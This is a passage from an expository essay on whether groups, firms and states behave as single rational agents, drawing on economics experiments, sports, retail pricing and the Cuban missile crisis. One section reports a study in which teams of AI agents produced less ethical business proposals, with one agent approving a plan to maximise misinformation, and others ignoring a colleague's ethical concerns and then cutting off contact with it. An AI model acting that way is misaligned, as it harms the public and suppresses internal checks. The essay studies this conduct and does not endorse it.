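Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals*, define a unitary group as one that must reach a joint decision and whose members have no conflicting interests in the payoffs. Many real groups have neither feature. Bornstein (2002), in *Intergroup conflict*, describes team games in which the rational choice for a member can differ from the rational choice for the team, and both can differ from what is best for the two competing teams together.

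For example, suppose the energy company and a rival each have three divisions, and each division has 2 million that it can keep or spend on a campaign against the other company. A campaign adds 1 million to every division of the company that runs it and takes 1 million from every division of the rival. A division that campaigns spends 2 million and gets back only 1 million, so it would rather keep its money. But its company as a whole gets back 3 million, so a single owner would order all three divisions to campaign. The rival loses 3 million from each campaign, so the two companies together lose 2 million.

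If a company acts as one agent and its rival is divided, each of the company's divisions ends with 3 million and each of the rival's loses 1 million. But if both companies are united, every division ends with nothing, and if both are divided, each division keeps its 2 million.

### Do teams play more like the players in game theory?

Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, and Kugler and colleagues each reviewed the experiments and concluded that groups usually follow the predictions of standard game theory more closely than individuals do. Those predictions assume that players want only money for themselves and make no mistakes in reasoning.

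In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People playing alone offer about 40 per cent on average, and responders often reject offers below 30 per cent. If responders cared only about money, they would accept any positive amount, so proposers should offer almost nothing. Bornstein and Yaniv, in *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game*, had groups of three discuss their offers face to face and share the proceeds equally. These groups demanded about 10 percentage points more than individuals did, according to *Suggested further reading*, an annotated list by Charness and Sutter.

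A lower offer isn't always more rational, though. If responders accept every offer of 40 out of 100 but only half the offers of 20, a proposer who offers 40 earns 60, while one who offers 20 earns only 40 on average.

In the trust game, selfishness can reduce the total amount the players earn. The first player sends some money to the second, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player starts with 10 and sends nothing, the pair ends up with 10 in total, instead of the 30 they would have if the first player had sent everything. People playing alone send about half of what they have and get back roughly what they sent. Kugler and colleagues report one experiment in which groups of three sent less than individuals, and another in which groups returned less.

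Experiments with the guessing game test reasoning more directly. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone else averages 50, the best choice is about 33, but if everyone works this out, the best choice is about 22, and so on down to the equilibrium of zero. Groups and individuals started with similar numbers, but groups learned faster from other players' choices, and their numbers fell faster over the next three rounds.

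None of this shows whether a player is consistent. Someone who always offers 40 per cent because she cares about fairness may have a well-defined utility function, and an economist who knew it could predict her offers. When groups are more selfish than individuals, a one-agent model that assumes selfishness will fit groups better, but that doesn't mean their preferences are more consistent.

### Why groups compete more

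In nearly all the experiments by the psychologists Insko, Schopler and their colleagues, groups defected more often than individuals in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Wildschut and colleagues pooled the research on this difference, called the discontinuity effect, in a 2003 review. The effect is larger when the two sides can talk freely before choosing, because talking makes individuals much more cooperative but does less to reduce groups' distrust of each other. It is also larger when group members make a joint decision that nobody can trace to any one of them.

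Greed and fear both seem to make groups more competitive than individuals. Members may encourage one another to be selfish and may expect the other group to be selfish too. Garza, Becker and Kugler separated the two motives by adding one game in which only greed is a reason to compete and another in which only fear is. Groups were more competitive than individuals in both, and the difference was larger in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both motives apply. In an experiment by Morgan and Tindale, a single member who wanted to defect led the group to defect more than half the time, so the groups did not simply follow the majority.

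Groups sometimes cooperate more than individuals. Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025), in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, describe an earlier experiment in which five-person teams voting by majority did so when the temptation to defect was fairly weak. Majority voting strengthens whichever tendency is more common. If each of five members independently has a 60 per cent chance of voting to cooperate, the team cooperates 68 per cent of the time, but if that chance falls to 40 per cent, the team's rate falls to 32 per cent.

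Teams can also be better at choosing rules that make cooperation worthwhile. In *The Individual-Team Discontinuity Effect on Institutional Choices*, Kamei and Tabero (2022) let players vote on how heavily to punish people who didn't contribute to a common fund. Teams voted for penalties high enough to deter free riding much more often than individuals did.

### The same people under a different voting rule

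Kim and colleagues' own experiment models an international crisis. One side has received a threat and must fight or give way. It is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. If it fights, the other side must choose between fighting and backing down, so a weak side may bluff. Participants played four versions with different stakes, ten times each, either alone or in teams of five. Some teams decided by majority, and others fought unless all five members voted against it.

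The teams were more responsive to payoffs. When fighting became more profitable against opponents' actual play, a team's log-odds of fighting rose about one and a half times as much as an individual's. Yet teams were no closer overall to the equilibrium, in which each side makes its best choice and draws correct conclusions from what the other does. A team that responds well to an opponent who bluffs too often will not play the equilibrium strategy, because that strategy is a best response to an opponent who bluffs at the equilibrium rate.

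Changing the voting rule can greatly change a team's behaviour even if every member votes as before. The table shows how often a team of five would fight if its members voted independently.

| Chance that each member votes to fight | Majority rule | Fight unless all vote against |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 83% |
| 60% | 68% | 99% |

In the experiment, members also voted differently depending on the rule. When a single vote was enough to start a fight, members of weak teams that had received a threat were less likely to vote to fight than under majority rule, and members of the opposing teams were more likely to.

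The standard equilibrium predicts the same behaviour under both voting rules, and it fit the results worse than assuming that everyone tossed a coin. People playing alone also departed from it, so its failure alone is not evidence against one-agent models. The effect of the voting rule is better evidence, because members of a team earned the same payoffs under either rule. Kim and colleagues fit the results much better with a model in which members share a goal, differ slightly in how they value each option, and vote under a stated rule. In 21 of 24 cases, this model, with one estimated number, correctly predicted whether players would fight more or less often than in equilibrium.

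### The same firm with a different pay rule

How members share their earnings can matter as much as how they vote. In *Price Competition Between Teams*, Bornstein and Gneezy (2002) set up markets with two firms of three people each. Every member named a price, and the firm with the lower total won the sale. In some firms, the members split the profit from a win equally, while in others each member received the price they had named.

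Under either pay rule, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name the lowest possible price. But if a member asks for 3 more and the firm still wins, she gains 3 when members keep their own price and only 1 when they share equally. The risk of losing the sale is the same under both rules, so she has more reason to ask for a high price when members keep their own. As Bornstein and Gneezy expected, prices fell towards the equilibrium much faster when members shared equally.

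In *Internal conflict, market uniformity, and transparency in price competition between teams*, Kurschilgen, Morell and Weisel (2016) repeated the experiment with 570 participants, who stayed in the same teams for 120 rounds. Prices were again higher in markets where both firms paid members their own price. But when one of these firms competed with a firm that shared earnings equally, the equal-sharing firm asked for slightly less and earned substantially more. Internal conflict therefore helped firms when their rivals also had it, because it kept prices up, but hurt them against a more united rival.

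Knowing how their rival paid its members also affected the prices teams set, raising them when both firms used the same pay rule and lowering them when the rules differed. A one-agent model that gives every firm the goal of maximising profit would miss these differences because it leaves out the pay rule.

But a single person can also depart from the equilibrium. *Repeated Price Competition Between Individuals and Between Teams* (Bornstein, Kugler and colleagues, 2008) found that prices were higher when individuals competed than when teams of two or three did. So an economist could not infer from high prices in a real market that the firms were internally divided.

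### Are a pair's purchases consistent?

Bruyneel, Cherchye and De Rock (2011) also tested consistency itself, in *Collective consumption models with restricted bargaining weights*. They gave 102 students the kind of revealed-preference test that economists had used on households. The students came to the laboratory in pairs of friends or romantic partners. Each student decided how to spend 10 euros on wine, orange juice and M&Ms at nine different sets of prices, once alone and once with the other member of the pair.

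The pairs were about as consistent as the individuals. Of the 102 individuals, 94 (92 per cent) each made choices that a single utility function could explain, as did 46 of the 51 pairs (90 per cent). The test was reasonably demanding, since about 82 per cent of randomly assembled sets of choices would have failed it.

This doesn't show that each pair had a single goal. The students also reported how they would divide what they bought, so Bruyneel and colleagues could test whether each pair behaved like two people bargaining efficiently. The table compares the single-goal model with the bargaining model, allowing for small mistakes in both.

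| Model | Pairs that passed | Random choices that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50 of 51 | 63% |
| Two members whose bargaining weights vary by at most 10% | 49 of 51 | 92% |

The bargaining model fits almost as many pairs as the one-agent model and rules out far more behaviour, so it is more informative. However, it has the advantage of using information about who consumed what, while the one-agent model uses only the totals.

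A stricter test suggests that some pairs only looked united. With no allowance for mistakes, 46 pairs passed the one-agent test, but only 32 divided their purchases as two members with constant weights would. At least 14 pairs therefore bought like one person without dividing the goods as a fixed partnership would. (Some may have failed because of unusual tastes, such as preferring a lot of either wine or juice to a mixture of both.)

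Decisions about risk separate capability from consistency more clearly. Rockenbach, Sadrieh and Mathauschek found that teams chose investments with a higher expected value and less total risk than individuals did. But in the same experiment, and in an earlier one by Bone, Hey and Suckling, teams and individuals showed no systematic difference in consistency, measured by how often they violated expected utility theory, which requires risky choices to fit a single utility function.

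In some experiments, groups were less consistent than individuals. Slaughter, Bagger and Li asked people to choose between job candidates and sometimes added a clearly inferior third candidate. This addition should not have affected the choice between the other two, but it did, and more so for groups than for individuals. Whyte found that groups were also more likely than individuals to keep putting money into a failing project.

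*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) studies biases that could make wars more likely, such as distrusting a proposal because an enemy made it. In three large experiments, groups showed these biases about as much as individuals did, whether or not the group had a leader, and diverse groups did no better than homogeneous ones. Evidence on consistency over time is more limited, because the people Jackson and Yariv tested chose for others individually, not as a group.

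### What makes a group capable?

Groups do best when one member can find the answer and show the others that it is right. In one well-known problem, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. According to Conversable Economist's *Are groups more rational than individuals* (2012), 85 per cent of individuals got this wrong in early research, but groups of two or three made fewer mistakes.

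Discussion helps a group less when nobody can demonstrate the right answer. Members tend to repeat what most of them already know, and may never mention a fact that only one of them knows. In the energy company, people in a meeting might catch an arithmetic error in a demand forecast but never hear about a crack that only one inspector has seen.

Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested whether some groups are generally more capable than others. They gave varied tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and in the first of the two studies, a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in performance. The members' average intelligence was only weakly related to this factor. Groups scored higher on it if their members were good at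 reading emotions from photographs of eyes and took more equal turns in conversation.

Bates and Gupta disagreed in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017). In three studies with 312 people, they found that members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and that equal turn-taking did not help. Credé and Howardson, who reanalysed earlier data the same year, doubted that a general factor existed. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), Riedl and colleagues pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how a group worked together predicted it better than members' individual skill.

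The larger sample supports the general factor, but researchers still dispute how much individual ability matters. Either way, the factor measures how well groups perform, not whether they have a single goal.

### From an afternoon in the laboratory to a standing organisation

These experiments are especially useful because researchers can assign a voting rule or a pay rule at random, whereas such rules seldom change by accident in real companies. If otherwise similar teams set different prices under different pay rules, the pay rule is the likely cause.

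But most of the experiments remove the conflicts that divide real organisations. Members usually receive the same payoff, nobody can promote or dismiss anyone, and the team breaks up at the end. Kim and colleagues gave participants new teammates in every round, so nobody could build an alliance or return a favour. Consistent choices by such teams are weak evidence that a company whose divisions have competed over budgets for years would also choose consistently.

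The results can also depend on small details of the procedure. Kocher and Sutter studied a game in which an employer offers a wage and a worker then chooses how much costly effort to make. Groups acting as the worker made more effort than individuals if they talked face to face, but not if they communicated by computer. In experiments where players divide money with a powerless recipient, Cason and Mui found that groups of two gave about as much as individuals, while Luhan, Kocher and Sutter found that groups of three gave almost 40 per cent less. The groups of three were also more anonymous than Cason and Mui's pairs, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the extra member.

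Members may also change as they work together. Luhan and colleagues found that people whose group had given little later gave less when they decided alone. If this happens over years in a company, its members' goals could become more alike, and a ninety-minute experiment would miss most of the change.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. In a long-running Alaskan betting pool on when river ice would break up, groups' bets were closer to the actual date and less spread out than individuals' bets. But Prather and Middleton found no significant difference in performance between mutual funds run by teams and those run by individuals. Barber, Heath and Odean found that investment clubs favoured shares they could give a good reason for buying more than individuals did, but these reasons did not improve the clubs' returns.

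### Can a capable organisation lose sight of its members' goals?

In a survey published in 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked a small group of scientists to rank animals, people, machines and organisations. Some ranked them by intelligence, and others by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals could explain an entity's behaviour. The entities that one group judged more intelligent tended to be those the other judged less coherent.

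However, the survey measured opinions, not behaviour. A famous university may seem less coherent than an ant simply because we know more about the university's internal quarrels than about the ant's inner life. A capable organisation also attempts more things, so it has more chances to contradict itself in public.

Sohl-Dickstein later helped run an experiment that measured what organisations did, using teams of AI agents. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same AI model. Ten were requests for consulting proposals, based on cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. In one, a bank wanted to expand and raise its profit margins. The other two were software projects: a news recommendation system that could attract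 more views by promoting misinformation, and a hospital treatment policy that could save money by missing cases of sepsis.

With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1, the teams met the business goals better on average but followed the company's published ethical principles less well. Human raters scored 74 of the consulting proposals without knowing who produced them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ethics score was 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused unethical requests more often, but this explained only about 22 per cent of the gap in the automated ethics scores.

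Shen and colleagues trace much of the problem to how the teams divided their work. A single agent had to consider the whole proposal, including its ethics. In a team, an agent that prepared only the financial projections often ignored ethics altogether. When another agent raised concerns by email, its colleagues often disregarded the concerns and then stopped writing to that agent. In one software project, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, although it had written a more balanced program itself.

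These teams were less ethical, but not necessarily less united. A team that consistently pursues profit and ignores everything else could fit a one-agent model very well, though its goal in the model would have to differ from the one its members pursue when they work alone. The same could happen in the energy company if the chief executive asked one office to cut costs and another to choose a site, and told neither about the safety requirements. An outsider might conclude that the company cared only about money, even if every employee would have put safety first if they had seen the whole plan.

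Adding reviewers did not close the gap, but using a different model sometimes did. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the hospital task. It stayed at 0.14 on the news task, where single agents and teams improved by the same amount. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Shen and colleagues found no general gap, and single agents already scored poorly on ethics.

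## Do real companies behave like single profit-seekers?

A team in a laboratory experiment keeps its earnings however badly it plays, but a company that keeps losing money usually has to close. Many economists think the threat of closure makes one-agent models reliable for companies, whatever happens inside them. Csaszar and Eklund observe that nearly all the models in standard textbooks on competition treat each firm as one agent, typically one that aims to maximise profit.

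### Competition as a filter

Friedman (1953) gave the classic defence of modelling a company as a single profit-seeker in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that businesses that don't come close to maximising their returns are unlikely to last, so economists can treat the survivors as if they maximised, whether their managers calculate, copy one another or guess. Friedman held that we should judge such an as-if claim only by its predictions. He thought asking businessmen how they make decisions was about as useful as asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long.

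Friedman didn't expect one model of a firm to suit every question. To predict how a permanent tax would affect cigarette prices, he would have treated the manufacturers as perfect competitors, which take the market price as given. But that model wrongly predicts how they responded to price control in the Second World War. Costs rose while the legal maximum price stayed fixed, so perfect competitors would have produced less, yet the manufacturers produced substantially more. Friedman's explanation was that each wanted to protect its brand and market share. Each manufacturer is a single agent in both accounts, so an analyst who has settled on a one-agent model still has to decide what the agent wants.

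The filter works poorly where competition is weak. Suppose the energy company could produce a unit of electricity for 30, but quarrels between its divisions raise the cost to 33. If rivals push the price down to 31, the company loses 2 on every unit and must reform or close. If it is the only supplier in its region and charges 45, it earns 12 a unit, and the quarrels can continue for decades. Investors might buy a badly run private monopoly and replace its managers, but they can't do this to a state-owned company, a ministry or an army.

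Even strong competition only removes firms that do worse than their rivals. If every firm makes the same mistake, none falls behind. The most profitable firm also may not be the one that tries to maximise profit. In our earlier example of strategic delegation, a firm that rewarded its manager partly for sales earned more than its profit-maximising rival.

### Would the owners agree on profit?

A company could also have a single goal because its owners agree on one. Economists have worked out conditions under which shareholders with different tastes would all want the company to maximise its market value. Suppose the energy company had private shareholders, and a new project would raise the value of its shares by 20 million after all costs. A retired shareholder who wants to spend money now could sell some shares, and a younger one who is saving could keep hers. Both would support the project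 because it would make them richer.

This argument assumes that shareholders can trade freely, including in the risks the project creates, and that the company is too small to affect market prices. If the company can raise the price of electricity, its owners may disagree about whether it should. A shareholder with 1 per cent of the company gains 10,000 from a price rise that adds 1 million to profit. If she also owns a factory whose electricity bill goes up by 15,000, she will vote against the rise, while a shareholder who buys no electricity from the company will vote for it.

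The argument also assumes that shareholders care only about money. Friedman later argued that a company should make money and let its shareholders give to whatever causes they like. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in 2017 that this fails when a company can prevent harm more cheaply than its shareholders can repair it. If the energy company saves 1 million by polluting a river that would cost 5 million to clean, shareholders who care about the river may prefer a lower profit. Hart and Zingales concluded that companies should pursue their shareholders' welfare instead of market value, and let them vote on such questions. But some shareholders will care more about the river than others, so the company again needs a way to combine different goals. With three or more options, majority votes could favour A over B, B over C, and C over A.

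### What football teams do on fourth down

Even when owners agree, the people they employ may not carry out their wishes well. Romer (2005) tested this in *Do Firms Maximize?* with American football teams, because their strategy on the field affects profit almost entirely through their chances of winning. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. On the fourth, it can kick, either at the posts for three points or far down the field so that its opponents start further from scoring. It can also "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponents get the ball where the play ends.

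Romer used play-by-play records of 732 games from 1998 to 2000. He first estimated the value of having the ball at each point on the field, measured by how many more points than its opponents a team goes on to score. Each position's value is the average of the points scored before the next position plus that next position's value, which counts as negative if the opponents have the ball. He looked only at the first quarter, when teams seldom need to take desperate risks. Teams rarely went for it on fourth down, so he estimated their chances of success from third-down plays.

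Suppose a team is two yards from its opponents' goal line. A kick almost certainly earns 3 points. A touchdown is worth about 7, and the team has about a three-in-seven chance of scoring one, so both choices are worth 3 points on average. But a failed attempt leaves the opponents with the ball beside their own goal line, a much worse position than they would have after either score. Taking this into account, Romer valued the attempt at about 3.7 points and the kick at 2.4. Attempting the touchdown would raise the team's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points, but teams kicked all nine times they were in this position.

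Teams were also far too cautious on the rest of the field. Romer's calculations favoured going for it on 1,068 fourth downs, but teams kicked on 959 of them. Better choices throughout each game would have won a typical team about one more game every three seasons. *What was lost?* (Yam and Lopez, 2019) compared teams that went for it with similar teams that didn't, and put the loss at about 0.4 wins a season. *Revisiting Romer* (Goff and Locke, 2019) generally confirmed his finding with 12 seasons of data.

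Friedman's argument should apply well here. Coaches earned about 3 million dollars a year on average, more than a fifth of them lost or left their jobs each year, and anyone could study the records of past games. But almost every team made the same error of being too cautious, so the error put none of them at a disadvantage.

### A mistaken team or a self-interested coach?

This caution may mean that the team is one agent that wants to win but misjudges the odds, or that it contains at least two agents with different goals, an owner who wants to win and a coach who also wants to keep his job. Notre Dame Magazine's *Far Afield* quotes the writer Michael Lewis, who called going for it "a risky career move" because it insults coaches who do things the old way. If the gamble fails, people may blame the coach for a defeat they would otherwise have blamed on the players.

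Better information should correct a mistake but do little to resolve a conflict of goals, whereas changing the coach's pay or job security should do the reverse. Romer proposed testing the effect of better information. He expected more data and better analysis to make coaches bolder if they were making mistakes, but not to change their choices if they simply disliked putting their chances of winning at risk during a game.

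NFL teams eventually became bolder on fourth down. Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* (2025) reports 456 attempts in the 2004 season, 451 in 2014 and 766 in 2024. PFF's *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* gives a record average of 30.75 attempts per team for the 2025 season, by its own count, up from 16.72 ten years earlier.

This is good evidence against a fixed dislike of risk, but it doesn't rule out career worries. Going for it endangers a coach's career mainly when few others do it. Once several respected coaches had started, the rest could follow without standing out, even if they had known the odds all along. Teams also succeeded on 57 per cent of these plays in 2024, up from 46 per cent in 2014, so some of the change may be a sensible response to better odds.

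Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, estimated how much risk coaches were willing to take between 2014 and 2022. In their model, a coach judges each option by a particular percentile of its possible results, and a low percentile means caution. In one of Romer's examples, a team that kicks has a 51 per cent chance of winning the game. Going for it has a 64 per cent chance of success. Success raises the team's chance of winning to 57 per cent, and failure lowers it to 47 per cent. A coach who judges by the 30th percentile would compare 47 per cent with 51 and kick, while one who judges by the median would compare 57 per cent with 51 and go for it.

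Sandholtz and colleagues found that coaches' tolerance for risk rose over the period but mostly stayed below what a statistical model of winning recommended. They warn that such models may recommend too much risk, partly because better teams go for it more often, which makes the gamble look easier than it is for an average team. Their method can't separate the two explanations, because it assumes that coaches choose optimally and attributes any caution to their attitude to risk.

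Roach and Owens (2024) found in *Updating Beliefs Based on Observed Performance* that coaches react more strongly to failed attempts earlier in the same game than to successful ones. This suggests that coaches are making a mistake, since one failure is weak evidence about the next attempt. But a coach who fears criticism might also react this way to avoid failing twice in one game. Comparing coaches who have long guaranteed contracts with coaches close to dismissal would better distinguish these explanations, provided that their teams were equally good.

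### The same price in every shop

Supermarket chains provide a test with much more money at stake. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017), in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, studied the prices of 1,365 products in 9,415 American food shops between 2006 and 2014. A chain that maximises profit should charge more where customers are less sensitive to price. If sales fall by *e* per cent when the price rises by 1 per cent, the best price is

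*c* · *e*/(*e* − 1),

where *c* is the cost of supplying one more unit. In a typical chain, *e* ranged from about 2.2 in the shops with the least sensitive customers to 2.8 in those with the most sensitive. A product that costs 1 should therefore sell for about 1.82 in the former and 1.55 in the latter, a difference of 17 per cent. The actual difference was about 0.4 per cent. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain could earn another 16.1 million dollars a year, or 1.6 per cent of its revenue, by varying its prices.

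They also followed 114 shops that moved from one chain to another. The shops stayed in the same places and served similar customers, but their prices quickly switched from the old chain's to the new chain's. This is strong evidence that the chain, not the local manager, sets the prices. So a chain can be very united and still fall well short of maximum profit.

Chains with less price-sensitive customers charged more, and the differences in average prices between chains were close to what the profit-maximising model implies. An economist could therefore use the model to predict a chain's general price level, but would mispredict how one shop responds to a local recession.

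DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect that the main cause is managerial inertia, by which they mean both mistakes and conflicts of interest within the firm. People in the industry told them that pricing teams often lacked sophistication, and that some would bear the costs of flexible pricing but get few of the benefits. A former executive said that managers typically responded to a proposed improvement with "if it doesn't solve my job I don't want your science." Friedman would have distrusted these interviews. A chain could test whether mistakes or conflicts of interest were to blame by showing its managers the estimated gain and then, if nothing changed, rewarding them for achieving it.

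Chains may also have good reasons to charge uniform prices, though two possible ones don't fit the evidence especially well. Customers might resent paying more than people elsewhere, but most of the gain from varying prices would come from differences between distant towns, whose customers rarely compare prices. Chains that commit to one price might compete less fiercely with one another, but shops with no competitors nearby were no more likely to adjust their prices to local demand.

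### Three departments set one fare

In *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021) observed a large American airline's fares and the decisions each department made. One department chooses the routes and the size of the planes. A second sets the possible fares for each flight, and a third, called revenue management, forecasts demand. A program then combines their decisions and calculates how many seats to sell at each fare.

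The program reserves seats for customers who will pay more later. In a simplified case, if a plane has 100 seats and 40 business travellers are forecast to book at the high fare, the program offers 60 seats at the low fare. If an analyst raises the forecast to 50, it offers only 50 low-fare seats. The program treats each day as a separate problem and does not account for customers who might choose another of the airline's flights.

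The departments often seemed to work against one another. The pricing department offered some fares so low that, by revenue management's own estimates, a higher fare would have brought in more money from fewer passengers. Revenue management exaggerated demand for 93 per cent of flights. But when Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated removing the low fares, or making the forecasts less exaggerated, while leaving everything else alone, the airline's revenue didn't rise. This was because the exaggerated forecasts partly made up for faults in the program and the fare menu.

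Hortaçsu and colleagues also calculated the fares that a single rational decision-maker would have charged on some of the smaller routes. Under those fares, which differed substantially from the actual ones, leisure travellers would have been better off, business travellers would have been worse off, and overall welfare would have been 11 per cent lower. A regulator who assumed that the airline was one rational agent could therefore misjudge its market power.

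This is direct evidence against the one-agent model, but it doesn't show that the departments want different things. Hortaçsu and colleagues couldn't see how the airline rewarded its staff. All three departments might want the highest possible revenue and still be stuck short of it, like the team in our earlier example whose divisions both did nothing. In that case, giving one department better information or introducing a new bonus might achieve little, and the airline would have to change several departments' decisions at once.

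### Who gets the money inside a company?

Conflicting goals should be easier to see when divisions compete for investment. A company that acts as one profit-seeking agent should invest where it expects the best return, regardless of who runs each division. In *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets*, Duchin and Sosyura (2012) studied division managers in America's largest listed companies. Managers who knew the chief executive through an earlier job, their education or a non-profit organisation received 9.2 per cent more capital, or about 5.3 million dollars a year, than similar managers who didn't.

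Friends of the chief executive might get more money because they are put in charge of divisions that need it. Duchin and Sosyura therefore looked at divisions that kept the same manager when the chief executive changed. The manager's ability and the type of business stayed much the same, while the manager's connection to the chief executive appeared or disappeared. Duchin and Sosyura estimated that connected managers got more money partly because they were appointed to richer divisions, but that the extra money they received after their appointment mattered about twice as much.

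So the flow of capital depends partly on who leads the company, which a model with one permanent set of preferences would miss. But this alone doesn't prove favouritism. A chief executive may trust what an old colleague tells her about a project, and a profit-seeking company should use that information. Favouritism should make investment less efficient, while better information should improve it. Connections were associated with less efficient investment and a lower company value in companies with weak oversight, but with better investment and a higher value in companies where head office found it hard to learn about the divisions.

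*Opening the Black Box*, a study of a single multinational conglomerate, provides clearer evidence of conflict. It compares planned with actual allocations after the company received unexpected cash. More powerful managers got more of the money and invested too much of it, and their units later performed worse. If better information had explained their larger share, their units would have performed better.

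Researchers disagree about which kinds of influence matter. Duchin and Sosyura found no significant effect of formal influence, such as seniority or a seat on the board. But McNeil and Smythe (2009), in *Division Manager Lobbying Power and the Allocation of Capital*, found that managers with longer tenure and higher positions received more capital, and that companies whose managers differed more in lobbying power were worth less. Benz, Demerjian and colleagues (2023), however, found that more able managers received substantially more capital and that this made their companies more valuable. A profit-seeking company can therefore be right to consider who runs a division when it allocates capital.

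### Does a new chief executive bring new goals?

If a company's goals are those of its head, they should change when she leaves, and her next company should adopt them. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar tested this in 2003 by tracking top managers who had moved between large American companies. They found that managers seemed to take a personal style with them. Some tended to borrow more or buy more companies wherever they worked, even after allowing for differences between their employers. On average, managers with business degrees were more aggressive and older managers were more cautious.

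However, boards don't appoint managers at random. Suppose the ministry decides that the energy company should stop building plants, and appoints a chief executive known for cutting investment. When building stops, she appears to have imposed her style, although the ministry made the decision before hiring her.

Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce therefore looked in 2013 at departures that boards hadn't chosen, such as those caused by death or illness. Companies' policies changed no more than usual after these departures, but much more after those that the board may have brought about. Fee and his colleagues also questioned the statistical test behind the earlier result, because the test could indicate personal styles even in data where they had shuffled the managers at random.

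Their results suggest that when a company changes policy under a new leader, the change often begins with the board. They don't show that chief executives are interchangeable, because a board that loses one unexpectedly may look for a successor with similar views. To predict what the energy company will do under its next chief executive, an analyst should find out why the last one left and what the ministry wanted when it chose her successor.

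## Is a state one player or many?

Most theories of international relations treat each state as one player, much as economics textbooks treat each firm as one profit-seeker. The best-known challenge to this view comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, and President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

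### Three explanations of a blockade

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) compares foreign policy to a chess game watched on a screen that shows only the pieces moving. A viewer will assume at first that one person is trying to win. After several games, she might suspect that a loose alliance of organisations is playing, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine. Or she might see Black lose a knight with no benefit except a rook left guarding the palace, and conclude that several players with different aims are bargaining over the moves.

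These possibilities correspond to Allison's three models. In the rational actor model, a government has one set of goals, and the analyst explains an action by finding the goal it serves best. On this account, the United States chose a blockade because doing so showed resolve, used American naval strength near Cuba, and let the Soviet Union retreat without humiliation.

In the organisational process model, a government is a collection of organisations with their own routines. Its leaders can choose only among programmes these organisations have already prepared, so the best prediction of what an organisation will do tomorrow is what it does today. In the bargaining model, officials with different aims and unequal power compete over policy, and the result may be something none of them intended.

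Allison sees some use in the rational actor model, but he shows how easily analysts can explain away its failed predictions. American intelligence predicted in the 1950s that the Soviet Union would build a large bomber force, and later that it would quickly build many intercontinental missiles. It did neither. Analysts could still call the failure to build the missiles a Soviet mistake and keep the model. Allison instead points out that the air force was weak within the Soviet military, and that the army, which controlled the missiles until 1960, was preparing for a war in Europe. The army's focus on Europe also helps explain why the Soviet Union built enough medium-range missiles to destroy its European targets three times over.

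### Finding the missiles, choosing a response and carrying it out

The date of the discovery mattered because it determined how long Kennedy had to decide before the missiles were ready to fire. Allison attributes the date to organisational routines. An American agent in Cuba saw the rear of a missile on 12 September, but such reports took 9 to 12 days to reach Washington. Officials needed about two weeks to process refugees' reports, most of which were inaccurate. On 4 October a committee decided to photograph western Cuba, but the successful flight took place ten days later, after the CIA and the Air Force argued about whose pilots should fly.

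Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, replies that much of the delay served the president's own aims. The committee had restricted flights over western Cuba in September because new Soviet anti-aircraft missiles might shoot down a plane. Losing a plane could have turned world opinion against all such flights and embarrassed Kennedy, who was urging patience over Cuba. A single cautious decision-maker might have restricted the flights too. Krasner also attributes half of the ten-day delay to engine failure and bad weather, though Allison had reported the engine failure only as speculation by intelligence officials.

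The choice between an air strike and a blockade better supports the organisational process model. The Air Force already had a plan to bomb in support of an invasion, so it proposed about 500 sorties against some 40 known missile sites. It had also classified the missiles as mobile and would not guarantee to hit them all. After Kennedy had chosen the blockade, civilian experts found that the missiles were not mobile. A model that takes a government's options as given can't show how the Air Force's routines made the air strike look worse. Still, Krasner doubts that a better estimate would have changed the decision. Kennedy had distrusted military forecasts since the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, his brother Robert thought a surprise attack would resemble Pearl Harbor, and the president could still order a strike if the blockade failed.

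Allison uses the bargaining model to explain why Kennedy ruled out doing nothing or relying on diplomacy. Either course would have hurt his party in the coming elections and weakened him in Congress, and Kennedy said he feared impeachment. Krasner answers that another president might have accepted those risks, so the explanation has to include what Kennedy himself valued.

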